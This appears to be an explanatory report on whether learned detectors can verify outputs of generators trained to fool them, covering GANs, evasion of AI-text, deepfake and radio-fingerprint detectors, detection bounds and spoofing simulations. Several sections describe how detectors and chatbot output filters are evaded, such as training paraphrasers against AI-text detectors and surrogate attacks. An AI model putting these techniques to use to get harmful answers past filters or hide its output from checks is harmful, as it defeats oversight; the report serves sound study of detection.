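# Can learned classifiers reliably verify the outputs of generators trained to fool them?

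## What does the classifier verify, and who is trying to fool it?

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. A learned classifier gets its sorting rule from examples. Engineers show a neural network items whose category they already know, adjust its internal numbers until its answers match, and then run it on items whose category is unknown. Some learned classifiers check whether an item, such as a radio signal, a photograph or an essay, is genuine or fit to use. Such a classifier is called a *detector*. Whatever produces the items is called a *generator*, which may be a signal synthesiser, an image model or a language model.

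A detector is harder to rely on when the people behind the generator want its outputs to pass, because they can look at what the detector rejects, change something, and try again. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces this kind of evasion back to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters from 2004. In 2013, two groups independently worked out how to use a neural network classifier's internals to calculate a small change to an input that changes its classification.

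### Three kinds of claim

People ask detectors to verify quite different things, and the differences affect what a forger has to achieve.

An *identity* claim is that an item came from one particular source, for example that a certain transmitter sent a signal. Every transmitter's hardware distorts its signal slightly, and this distortion, called a radio fingerprint, can identify the device. The path through the air distorts the signal further. Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Network for Wireless Signal Spoofing*, simulated a receiver whose neural network used such distortions to distinguish one intended transmitter from all others. A detector that checks for one device or person is called an *authenticator*.

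An *origin* claim, such as "a human wrote this text", is looser because it concerns a whole class of sources. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran the commercial text detector GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Half of the six admissions cycles predated ChatGPT, which let them check for wrongful flags, and GPTZero flagged virtually none of the essays from those cycles. In the 2025 cycle, it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants, although the programme prohibited AI use.

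Text doesn't always have a clearly human or AI origin, though. GPTZero's "AI written" category includes text that a person wrote and an AI then rewrote. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that GPTZero flagged 38–49% of scientific abstracts that a language model had only lightly edited, and that its competitor Pangram flagged 64–80%. Whether those flags are mistakes depends on what "a human wrote this" means.

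An *acceptability* claim is about the item itself, for example that an answer is harmless or a solution is correct. An AI company may put a classifier, called an *output filter*, between its chatbot and the user to block answers that would help someone build a weapon. Identity and origin, by contrast, are facts about an item's history, and they may leave no trace in the item. A student and a language model can produce the same sentence, and no detector that reads only the sentence can then tell which of them wrote it. A forger of essays or signals therefore succeeds by imitating the genuine article perfectly. An attacker trying to get past an output filter needs an answer that passes but is still harmful, so making it identical to a harmless one gains nothing. This makes the attack harder, but the defender has a comparable difficulty, because "harmful" is a much vaguer category than "sent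 by transmitter T".

### How a detector teaches a forger

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) turned the contest between generator and detector into a method for building generators. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into an output such as a picture. The *discriminator* receives a mixture of real and generated pictures and outputs the probability that each is real.

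Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator, many thousands of times. One step adjusts the discriminator's parameters so that it labels the current batch better. The next keeps the discriminator fixed and adjusts the generator's parameters so that its pictures score as more likely to be real. Formally, this is a minimax game, in which one network minimises the quantity that the other maximises. Goodfellow and his co-authors compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with competition driving both to improve until the counterfeits pass as genuine.

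The generator depends on the discriminator to learn how to change its pictures, which matters for verification. For every pixel of a generated picture, the training procedure calculates whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the discriminator's "real" score. Together, these directions form the *gradient*, which the procedure passes back through the picture to the generator's parameters. The generator receives no real pictures, so everything it learns about them comes through the discriminator's scores. *Image Generation Models* (2026) notes that the discriminator has no further role once training ends, and the generator makes images on its own.

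A discriminator can also train the generator badly. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the generator can collapse onto a few outputs that happen to pass if it trains for too long against an outdated discriminator. Early in training, by contrast, the discriminator rejects crude fakes so confidently that a small improvement barely changes the score, which gives the generator little to learn from. To avoid this, they changed what the generator maximises.

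Most of today's generators are not GANs. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) counts GANs as one of five major families. Virtually all large language models belong to another, the autoregressive models, which produce text one piece at a time without a discriminator. But someone who wants to fool a detector can use existing AI-text detectors in place of a discriminator. *AuthorMist* (David and Gervais, 2025) did this to train a small language model that paraphrases text. For each input, the model wrote several paraphrases, and the reward for each was one minus the detectors' average probability that it came from an AI. The update then made paraphrases with above-average rewards more likely. This method needs only an interface that accepts text and returns a score, which many commercial detectors offer, so the attacker doesn't have to know how a detector works.

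### What the attacker has

How much an attacker can learn from a detector depends on how much access they have to it. The weakest attacker has no access and may not even know that a detector exists. A slightly stronger attacker guesses at what will fool it, which is common in practice. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 evasion attempts among them, in which the attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than any kind of optimisation.

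An attacker can fool a classifier by submitting items and seeing only a yes or a no for each. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, considered this the realistic case because deployed systems seldom reveal their scores. Their method starts from an image that already gets the desired verdict, however odd it looks, and moves it in small random steps towards the image the attacker wants to submit, keeping only the steps that preserve the verdict. On standard image classifiers, the final alterations were about as small as those from attacks with full access to the model.

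Query-based attacks can require up to tens of thousands of highly similar queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), and a defender monitoring queries could notice the pattern. NIST reports that recent query-based techniques typically need fewer than 1,000, which would give a defender less to notice.

A classifier is easier to fool when the attacker can see its scores and not just its yes/no verdicts. If a small edit moves the score from 0.93 to 0.91, the attacker learns something even though the verdict would not have changed. By repeating such measurements many times, the attacker can approximate the gradient. *StealthRL* (2026), which studies paraphrasing attacks against text detectors, assumes that the attacker sees the detector's confidence but none of its internals. Defenders can slow the attacker down by rounding the scores or adding noise to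 them.

The most access an attacker can have is full access to the classifier, including its gradients. *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) measured the effect of such access on a detector of synthetic images. It used the AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine image; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The detector had an AUC of about 0.95 on ordinary fakes. Carlini and Farid used its gradients to reduce the AUC to 0.0005 while changing at most the lowest-order bit of each pixel. This is far worse than chance, because the detector now ranked nearly every fake as more authentic than the real photographs.

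An attacker without access to the detector can still train against a *surrogate*, a copy or stand-in, and hope that what fools one fools the other. Carlini and Farid trained their own detector, whose error rate was about three times that of the target, and built fakes against it without using the target. The target's AUC still fell to 0.22. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) describes a recent example for text called SHADE, a small language model that learned to evade detection in a research competition by training against a stand-in based on the previous year's task. The attacker has complete access to the surrogate but not to the target, so success depends on how similar the two models are, and the attacker may not find out whether the fakes work until submitting them.

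### Who moves last

In a GAN, the discriminator keeps training in response to the generator. Most experiments on evasion instead use a *frozen detector*, which stays the same while the generator adapts. This is the attacker's best case, and it also fairly describes any deployed detector between updates.

Under the usual definition of an adaptive attack, the attacker moves after the defender. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack constructed after the defence is complete, with knowledge of that defence. If the defender then changes the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive, and the tester has to build a new one. So if researchers retrain a detector on the attacker's fakes and report that detection has recovered, they have given the defender the last move and don't yet know how the new detector performs against an attack built for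 it.

Retraining can help a lot. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) tested adaptive attacks on image classifiers against several defences. The attacks did well against all but one, and that one adapted too. But a defender needs correctly labelled examples of the new fakes, and nobody has labelled the ones that got through.

A detector's accuracy on ordinary fakes is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on adaptive ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for detecting images subtly altered to mislead a classifier. On handwritten digits, two of the methods caught about 98% of altered images when the attacker didn't know about them. When the attack took the detector into account, it succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger.

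Text detectors show a similar gap. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts or on a set of texts from recent language models. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, the same two tools missed more than 96% of AI rewrites that had been run through a "humaniser", a tool that rewords machine text to read as human. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different texts, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

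A test on ordinary fakes measures a detector's average performance on whatever the generator happens to produce, whereas an adaptive attacker searches for the fakes that the detector misses. If a detector misses 2% of ordinary fakes, there is a region where it fails, and an attacker who finds that region can produce every later fake from inside it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) says that "defending against a naïve attacker is not hard" and would keep tests with unaware attackers only as a sanity check. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which covers attacks on Google's AI model through instructions hidden in the material it reads, gives such tests a slightly larger role, as a baseline.

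They do show how a detector performs on people who aren't trying to beat it, and there can be many such people. For example, the admissions office that Isley and colleagues studied ran no detection software, so its applicants had little reason to disguise anything.

### Counting the errors

Most detectors output a score and count an item as fake if the score is above a chosen threshold. The *false positive rate* is the share of genuine items that the detector wrongly flags. The *evasion rate*, which much of the literature calls the false negative rate, is the share of generated items that it accepts. Making a detector stricter raises the false positive rate and lowers the evasion rate. The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where these two rates are equal. The AUC does not depend on the choice of threshold. For example, admissions staff who judged essays by eye in Isley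 and colleagues' study reached an AUC of 0.70, measured against GPTZero's labels.

The names of the errors can be misleading. Shi and colleagues use "false alarm" when the authenticator accepts a stranger's signal, which is an evasion, and "misdetection" when it rejects a genuine signal, which is a false positive. Before any sophisticated spoofing, the rates of these errors were 7.86% and 7.34%, respectively. Testers also have to decide how to count intermediate verdicts. Epoch AI, a research group that tested three text detectors, counts a "Mixed" verdict on a wholly AI-written passage as a miss.

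A single figure such as the AUC can hide poor performance at the threshold people use. In the approach that Jabarian and Imas (2025) therefore take in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, an institution first caps the errors it will tolerate, then checks which detectors can meet that cap. With false positives capped at 0.5%, only Pangram met the cap without losing accuracy.

The chance that a flagged item is fake depends on how common fakes are, as well as on the detector's error rates. If 100 of 10,000 items are fake, a detector that catches 90% of fakes and has a 1% false positive rate flags 90 fakes and 99 of the 9,900 genuine items. If the forgers adapt until 76% of their fakes get through, about the rate that Shi and colleagues' trained radio spoofer reached in simulation, the detector flags only 24 fakes and the same 99 genuine items.

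| 10,000 items, 100 of them fake | Ordinary fakes (10% evade) | Adaptive fakes (76% evade) |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 90 | 24 |
| Genuine items flagged | 99 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 48% | 20% |
| Fakes accepted | 10 | 76 |
| Genuine items accepted | 9,801 | 9,801 |
| Share of accepted items that are fake | 0.10% | 0.77% |

More than half of a classifier's flags can be wrong even before anyone tries to fool it, if what it looks for is rare. Axelsson (1999) made this point about software that watches computer logs for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He assumed a million log records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. If a detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags one innocent record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms are false. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms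 are real, and the person on duty soon starts ignoring them. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system far more than the detection rate does.

That holds for anyone who acts on the flags. Someone who uses a detector to *verify* items acts on the acceptances, so the harmful errors are the fakes that evade detection. In the table, 1% of items were fake before the check. An accepted item has a 0.1% chance of being fake if the forgers are ordinary and a 0.77% chance if they are adaptive, which makes checking against adaptive forgers barely worthwhile.

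Fakes can also be common, as with the admissions essays. If half of the 10,000 items are fake, the same detector facing the same adaptive forgers accepts 4,950 genuine items and 3,800 fakes, so 43% of the items it accepts are fake.

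## How good can any detector be?

A detector may miss a fake because its designers trained it poorly, or because nothing distinguishes the fake from a genuine item. To separate the two cases, theorists study an ideal detector, which has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how often the genuine source and the generator each produce every possible item. No real detector can outperform it, so a generator that can fool it can also fool any real detector.

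Let p(x) be the probability that the genuine source produces an item x, and q(x) the probability that the generator does. For continuous data, such as radio signals, p and q are probability densities, and the argument is the same.

### The optimal discriminator

Let D(x) be the probability that a GAN's discriminator gives to x being genuine. In the standard objective of Goodfellow and colleagues, the discriminator maximises

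V = (average of log D(x) over genuine items) + (average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated items)

and the generator minimises the same quantity. The first term is highest when D(x) is close to 1 on genuine items, and the second when D(x) is close to 0 on generated ones. The logarithm falls without limit as its argument approaches 0, so a confident mistake costs the discriminator far more than a hesitant one.

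Suppose that the generator stays fixed. Item x enters the first average with weight p(x) and the second with weight q(x), so its contribution to V is

p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)).

An ideal discriminator can choose D(x) separately for each item and so maximise each contribution on its own. Setting the derivative to zero gives p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 − D(x)), and therefore

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

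If the genuine source produces an item three times as often as the generator does, the best score for that item is 3/4. This holds when half of the items are genuine, as in GAN training. When fakes are rarer, the item is more likely to be genuine, but the ranking of items and the AUC stay the same.

Substituting D* into V gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q, which measures how much the two distributions differ. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when they are identical, so the generator can reduce V to −log 4 at best, and only when q = p. D* is then 1/2 for every item, and the discriminator can do no better than chance. If the generator produces any kind of item even slightly too often or too rarely, D* moves away from 1/2 on those items and the ideal detector beats chance.

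Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training ends at q = p if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and each update adjusts q directly. They acknowledged that the proof doesn't cover real training, which adjusts a network's parameters and so changes q only indirectly.

### How much a small difference is worth

A detector can beat chance and still be useless. The usual way to measure how much room it has is the total variation distance, or TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same event. An event is anything one could check about an item, such as whether a text has a sentence of more than 30 words. "The detector flags this item" is also an event. So the catch rate, the share of fakes that the detector flags, can exceed the false positive rate by at most the TV:

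catch rate ≤ false positive rate + TV.

This holds at every threshold. Plot the highest catch rate it allows against the false positive rate, take the area under the line, and the result is the bound that Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, applied to text detectors:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

| TV between genuine and generated items | Highest possible AUC | Highest possible catch rate at a 1% false positive rate | Lowest possible evasion rate at that threshold |
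|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 9% |

Even the best possible detector in the middle row, with an AUC of 0.875, would miss about half of the fakes at a university that tolerates only a 1% false positive rate. Catching 90% of them at that rate requires a TV of at least 0.89, so the two distributions can hardly overlap.

The bound holds for any two distributions. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that p could be one person's writing and q the output of a model trained to imitate that person, so the bound also applies to claims that a particular person wrote a text.

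The ideal detector often does worse than these figures. It reaches the AUC bound at a TV of 0.1 only if a tenth of the fakes have a feature that no genuine item has, a tenth of the genuine items have a feature that no fake has, and the rest are distributed identically. Differences are usually more diffuse. Suppose the only difference is a feature found in three quarters of fakes and one quarter of genuine items. The TV is 0.5, but the best possible AUC is 0.75, not 0.875. At a 1% false positive rate, the best detector catches only 3% of the fakes, because it can flag only one in 25 of the items with the feature.

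### Many items from one source

These limits apply to a detector that judges one item at a time. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a defender often has several items from the same source. For example, someone who wants to know whether a bot runs a social media account can read all of the account's posts.

Suppose that the TV per item is 0.1, because 60% of fakes and 50% of genuine items have some feature. One item reveals almost nothing. In 1,000 independent items from one source, though, the feature should turn up about 600 times if they are fake and about 500 times if they are genuine, so the defender can count and draw the line at 550. A standard result on sums of independent events, the Chernoff bound, limits the probability of landing on the wrong side to exp(−nδ²/2), where n is the number of items and δ the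 TV per item. Here that is exp(−5), or 0.7%, for each kind of error. The TV between a batch of fakes and a batch of genuine items is therefore at least

1 − 2 exp(−nδ²/2) = 1 − 2 × 0.0067 ≈ 0.987.

A detector that can catch only 11% of fakes when judging single items can catch more than 99% of fake batches while flagging fewer than 1% of real ones. In principle, this works for any generator with q ≠ p, however small the difference.

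Chakraborty and colleagues also claim, incorrectly, that the best detector attains the AUC bound for every pair of distributions. It always attains the bound on the sum of its two errors at one threshold, but the example of the 3% catch rate shows that it can fall short of the AUC bound. Their main conclusion still holds, because the best AUC is always at least (1 + TV)/2, which also approaches 1 as the batch grows.

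The number of items needed grows as 1/δ². At a TV of 0.01 per item, the same assurance requires 100,000 items. Small batches help much less, because the TV of a batch cannot exceed the sum of the TVs of its items. Five essays with a TV of 0.1 each have a combined TV of at most 0.5, so the student's teacher can do no better than the middle row of the table.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the idea on news articles and encyclopaedia paragraphs, using GPT-2 passages as the fakes. When a simple classifier judged two passages from the same source together, its AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. That gain is suspiciously large, because two independent scores with an AUC of 0.73 would combine to about 0.81 if they were roughly normally distributed. Some of the gain probably comes from how the team rebuilt the data into pairs. They also found that detectors improve as passages get longer, which fits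 the theory better.

### What an adaptive generator does to the batch argument

The calculation assumes that the defender knows which items share a source. This assumption is reasonable for an account that posts every day, but less so for a forger who can open a thousand accounts and post once from each. It fails completely when the decision concerns a single item, such as an application essay or a login. In *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, a survey that sets the two results side by side, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) concede that how much text one source supplies depends on the application.

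An account that the defender can track may still mix fakes with genuine items. If one item in ten is fake, the total variation distance per item falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the defender needs a hundred times as many items.

The assumption that items are independent is another weak point. A thousand copies of one message contain no more evidence than one copy, and a thousand variations on it may not contain much more. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent items, and the number required grows with the strength of the dependence and the size of the dependent groups. But the extension treats dependence as a fixed property of the text, and a forger can create it deliberately, for instance by tracking the running total of a telltale feature and keeping it at the level a genuine source would produce.

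The most serious problem is that the generator can reduce δ. In the example above, if it discards a third of the outputs that have the feature, the feature's frequency falls from 60% to exactly 50%. A frozen detector that counts this feature is then useless, no matter how many items it sees. The ideal detector might find some other difference, since removing one feature does not make q equal to p, but a real detector would need retraining to find it. Each time the forger halves the TV, the defender needs four times as many items.

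Chakraborty and colleagues tested detection on generated passages that a ready-made program had paraphrased. Detection dropped by about 15% but still improved with length. The paraphraser was not trained against the detector, so the test is weak evidence about generators trained to fool one.

*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) examines whether a detector can still identify a language model's text, if the text is long enough, when an adversary deliberately alters it. The paper assumes that each next token (a word or a piece of one) depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens. At every position, with probability ε, the adversary replaces the language model's choice with a token from any distribution, which may depend on everything written so far.

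How well any detector can perform depends on the human writer whom the model most resembles. For each writer, there is a largest factor by which the model's probability for any token, in any context, exceeds the writer's. R is the smallest of these factors across all writers. If the adversary can alter a fraction ε of tokens, and ε is at least 1 − 1/R, it can make the text follow the closest writer's distribution exactly. Any detector's worst-case error rates then add up to at least 1, which is no better than guessing, however long the text is. If ε is smaller, some detector exists whose errors shrink towards zero as the text grows. The threshold is 20% of tokens if the model's probability exceeds the closest writer's by a factor of at most 1.25, and 90% if the largest factor is 10, even for a single token.

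The second figure is probably too favorable to the defender. The model assumes the adversary alters text at the same rate everywhere, but a real editor could concentrate on the few places that reveal the generator. If those places are rare, a text may also need to be longer than anything people write before it can be detected.

The theorem also bears on how the diversity of human writers affects detection. This diversity can help a forger. A detector that checks whether *some* human wrote a text must avoid false positives on every kind of human writer, so the forger only has to resemble one of them. Chakraborty and colleagues, by contrast, expect the same diversity to make the human distribution hard for a language model to match.

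Many detectors average a score over all tokens, so a few planted tokens with extreme scores can outweigh the rest of the text. Building on their proof, Li and colleagues reduced this effect by limiting how much any one token can shift the average. The limit raised the catch rate of the detector Binoculars by 27 percentage points, at a target false positive rate of 5%, when human text replaced 20% of a machine text at random positions. Most gains were smaller, and another detector gained a median of 2 to 4 points on a public benchmark with many kinds of alteration.

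### Detectors of limited size

The ideal detector has access to p and q for every item. A real detector is a neural network with a limited number of parameters, which weakens the result that only a perfect generator reduces the detector to chance accuracy.

In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) considered a generator that only replays a fixed collection of genuine items. They proved that if the discriminator has k parameters, a collection of about k/ε² items, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, is enough to keep the discriminator's average scores on genuine and generated items within ε of each other. For a network with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 100 million items, a tiny fraction of all possible photographs.

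The proof works by counting. A network with k parameters can represent only a limited number of meaningfully different scoring rules. For any one rule, the average score over a large random sample is very likely to be close to the average over the whole distribution. With enough items in the sample, this holds for all of the rules at once, so no setting of the parameters lets the discriminator tell the generator's outputs from genuine ones. Showing the discriminator more genuine examples during training doesn't help, because it is limited by its number of parameters.

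This generator is as bad as it could be by the measure of the previous sections, because for continuous data the TV between a finite collection and the true distribution is 1. The ideal detector never errs, since it only has to check whether an item is in the collection. But a network of the given size cannot distinguish the generator's outputs from real data, however it is trained. A much larger network could memorise the collection, and a defender who kept records might notice the repeats.

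A detector's failure is therefore poor evidence that a generator has matched the genuine distribution. Arora and colleagues compare this to pseudorandomness in computer science, where a sequence only has to look random to tests of limited power. They also proved that a generator can fool detectors without replaying samples. For any target distribution, some mixture of ordinary generator networks can fool every discriminator with k parameters, and the number of networks needed grows roughly in proportion to k. The proof shows that such a mixture exists, but not whether training would find it.

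### Why adding a "suspicious" verdict helps less than it seems

Some attackers slightly alter an existing item, as Carlini and Farid did, instead of generating one from scratch. It is hard to build a classifier that gets every altered item right. It seems easier to build one that can refuse to answer when an item looks tampered with.

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the second task is nearly as hard as the first. Call a detector robust at distance ε if it labels an original item correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version of it altered by up to ε. From any such detector, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never refuses and is robust at distance ε/2:

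1. Run the detector on the item. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the item, search everything within ε/2 of the item for something that the detector accepts, and use the label of whatever turns up.

The search always succeeds, because the unaltered original lies within ε/2 of the altered item and the detector accepts it. Anything else the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered item, so it lies within ε of the original. The detector is robust at that distance, so it must have labelled what the search found correctly. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

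Nobody could run this classifier, because it would have to search every possible alteration of an image. But it needs no more training data than the detector, and the limited evidence available suggests that data limits robustness more than computing power does. Tramèr therefore proposes the construction as a plausibility check. If a paper's detector would imply a classifier much better than any yet built, the paper's evaluation was probably too weak. Of 14 published detectors, 12 failed this check, and later attacks completely broke many of them. For defences with mathematical proofs, where a weak attack cannot inflate the results, detection and classification results agree closely. On a standard set of small images, the best proven detector had an error rate within 3% of what the construction predicted from the best proven classifier.

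The theorem also applies when the labels are "real" and "fake". Adding a third label, "tampered with", to a deepfake detector at most doubles the size of the alterations it can withstand, compared with what a robust two-label detector could achieve from the same data. The theorem doesn't cover fakes generated from scratch, because its proof requires a correctly labelled original close to the altered version.

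### What a statistical guarantee covers

Some recent text detectors come with proven error rates. The proofs are sound, but each limits only one kind of error, under conditions that an adaptive generator can break.

*AdaDetectGPT* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that limits the evasion rate. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one. The detector recomputes these probabilities for a text and compares the tokens that appear with what the model would have produced on average. If the model wrote the text, the differences tend to cancel out, and for a long text their scaled sum follows a normal distribution. The operator can therefore set a threshold that misses, say, 5% of the model's texts without having seen any of them. The actual rate approaches 5% as texts get longer, provided that a condition on the variance holds.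 The false positive rate is only guaranteed to approach the lowest that this family of detectors can achieve, which might still be high.

All of this requires the probabilities of the model that wrote the text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish theirs, so for closed models the researchers substituted an open model, Google's Gemma 2. The detector still achieved an average AUC of 0.96 on text from GPT-4o, but that result was measured on particular texts, and the proof doesn't apply when a substitute model is used. The proof also doesn't apply if someone fine-tunes the model or edits its output, since the tokens no longer come from the distribution that the detector uses.

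A year later, several of the same researchers took the opposite approach. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that limits the false positive rate and needs no access to the generator. The researchers collected human writing in eight fields, such as medicine, law and news, all from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The detector scores a new text and compares it with human texts in the same field. If fewer than about 1% of the human texts score higher, it flags the new text at the 1% level. With enough human texts for comparison, it will wrongly flag about 1% of new human texts from the same field, whatever the score measures.

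The calibration involves only p, so a forger can't affect it, but it also doesn't limit how many fakes the detector misses. A detector that flagged 1% of texts at random would satisfy the same guarantee. How many fakes a detector catches depends on q, which the forger controls.

The detector's guaranteed limit on false positives held on RAID, a public benchmark, but its detection rate, which has no guarantee, fell by about half. On held-out texts like its training data, with fakes by GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Grok, it caught between 83% and 99% of fakes at the 1% false positive level, depending on the field. On RAID, it caught 45% of texts by the older GPT-4, with a false positive rate of 0.7%. The change of generator doesn't explain the whole drop, because the RAID texts also differ in other ways, including their subject matter and, for some, deliberate alterations. The researchers plan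 to retrain the detector regularly as new models appear.

Its false positive guarantee could also fail because human writing from before 2022 may be a poor guide to the writing of people who now read machine text every day, or of groups the collection under-represents. Chakraborty and colleagues cite a study in which detectors wrongly flagged a significant share of essays by non-native English speakers.

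A limit on false positives suits someone who acts on a detector's flags, but verification requires a limit on false negatives. The 2025 detector provides one, but only when the generator is known and unmodified.

### How close do generators get?

None of these theorems tells us how far q is from p for any real generator. Sadasivan and colleagues consider the true TV between bodies of text extremely hard to estimate, because there are far too many possible texts to count how often each occurs. They tried two substitutes. In one, they trained small networks on artificial three-token sequences, for which they could calculate the TV exactly, and found that the TV fell as the networks grew. In the other, they sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups, replaced each token with its group, and compared the model's output with the web text it had learned from. Larger versions of the model again came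 closer.

Neither experiment shows that the TV is small for real text. The second method tends to underestimate the distance, because putting tokens into five groups discards most of the differences that a detector could use. GPT-2 was also trained only to continue web text, while the models people use now are trained further to be helpful. There is no particular reason to expect this further training to bring their style closer to that of human writers, and it may take it further away.

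Working detectors provide better evidence, at least for showing that a TV is large. The catch rate cannot exceed the false positive rate by more than the TV, so any measured gap between the two is a lower limit on the TV, apart from sampling error. The 2026 detector's results imply a TV of at least 0.44 for the RAID texts and above 0.8 in every field of the detector's own data. Commercial detectors that make almost no errors on ordinary machine text imply a TV close to 1. So today's generators are far from q = p when nobody is trying to hide their output. Detectors cannot similarly establish that a TV is small, because a detector that fails may be too limited, as Arora and colleagues' replaying generator shows.

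An adaptive generator will be closer to p, but the forger also wants the outputs to serve a purpose, and this may limit how close it can get. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a language model that helps people with moderate English write better. If it works, its text differs from what those people would have written, and a detector could pick up the difference. A student who wants a better essay than they could write has the same problem if the detector has their earlier work for comparison. The problem mostly disappears if the detector tests only whether some human wrote the essay, since good human essays exist.

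When a detector checks whether answers are acceptable, the attacker's goal inherently conflicts with avoiding detection. Suppose an attacker needs half of a model's answers to be harmful, while almost no legitimate answers are. The probability that an answer is harmful then differs by about 0.5 between the two distributions, so the total variation distance (TV) between them is at least about 0.5, however the attacker words the answers. An ideal detector could always exploit this difference, but a learned one may fail to recognise harm in the form the attacker gives it.

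A radio spoofer faces no such conflict. In practice, it is limited by how well it can observe the genuine signal and how precisely its hardware can reproduce it.

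## Can a spoofer learn to imitate a radio that a neural network authenticates?

Cheap wireless devices such as sensors often lack the computing power for conventional cryptography, so engineers have proposed recognising them by their radio fingerprints. The receiver identifies the fingerprint, usually with a neural network, and the transmitter needs no changes. This is secure only if fingerprints are hard to copy. A spoofer that records a genuine signal and rebroadcasts it also adds its own hardware's distortions, which can expose it.

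A more sophisticated spoofer could learn to compensate for those distortions. In *Generative Adversarial Network in the Air*, Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2020) simulated such a spoofer, extending their 2019 study to radios with several antennas and to moving spoofers.

### The link under attack

The simulation places a genuine transmitter and the defender's receiver 10 units apart. The transmitter sends two bits at a time by choosing one of four phases (positions in the wave's cycle) for its radio wave. Its hardware adds a fixed phase shift. The path through the air weakens the signal and shifts its phase by a further, random amount, and the received signal also contains noise. The receiver records eight bits, sent as four successive phases, and measures the wave 100 times during each phase. The detector classifies these measurements together as one item.

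The detector is a small network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons each. Shi and colleagues trained it on 1,000 items, each labelled as coming from the genuine transmitter or not, and tested it on another 1,000. It rejected 37 of the 504 genuine items, a false positive rate of 7.34%, and accepted 39 of the 496 others, an evasion rate of 7.86%. This evasion rate is the baseline for spoofing because a spoofer could achieve it by transmitting random signals.

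Replaying a recorded signal raises the evasion rate to 36.2%. The recording preserves the genuine transmitter's phase shift, but the replayed signal has also travelled through the air twice and passed through the spoofer's hardware. The spoofer doesn't know how strong the signal should be when it arrives, so it can only rebroadcast at a fixed power.

### A GAN split between two radios

The learning spoofer consists of two radios, a transmitter that runs the generator of a GAN and a receiver that runs the discriminator. The spoofer's receiver is only 0.1 units from the defender's, so both should receive nearly the same signal, and a forgery that fools one should fool the other. The discriminator is therefore a surrogate for the defender's detector, which the spoofer never queries. The spoofer also doesn't need to know how the genuine transmitter encodes its data.

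Training repeats three steps:

1. The spoofer's receiver collects genuine signals and forgeries, starting with 500 of each. The spoofer's transmitter attaches a flag to every forgery, so the receiver knows which is which.
2. The receiver trains the discriminator to tell them apart and sends its verdicts back, one bit at a time.
3. The transmitter uses the verdicts to update the generator, which turns random numbers into signals, and broadcasts new forgeries.

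Shi and colleagues intend this to be the standard GAN game, played over the air. Their printed formulas contain sign errors and, taken literally, would reward the discriminator for accepting forgeries, but their description in words matches the standard objective. More importantly, they don't explain how the generator learns from a one-bit verdict. A GAN's generator normally learns from the gradient of the discriminator's score, and a one-bit verdict has no gradient.

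Training stopped after 478 passes, when the losses of both networks had roughly settled. The forgeries then got past the defender's detector 76.2% of the time.

### Antennas and position

Additional antennas can help either side. The table shows evasion rates when the genuine transmitter has one antenna.

| Defender's antennas | Spoofer's transmitting antennas | Replay | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36.2% | 76.2% |
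| 1 | 2 | 47.6% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 4 | 45.8% | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 33.2% | 62.0% |
| 4 | 2 | 32.2% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 4 | 37.4% | 81.2% |

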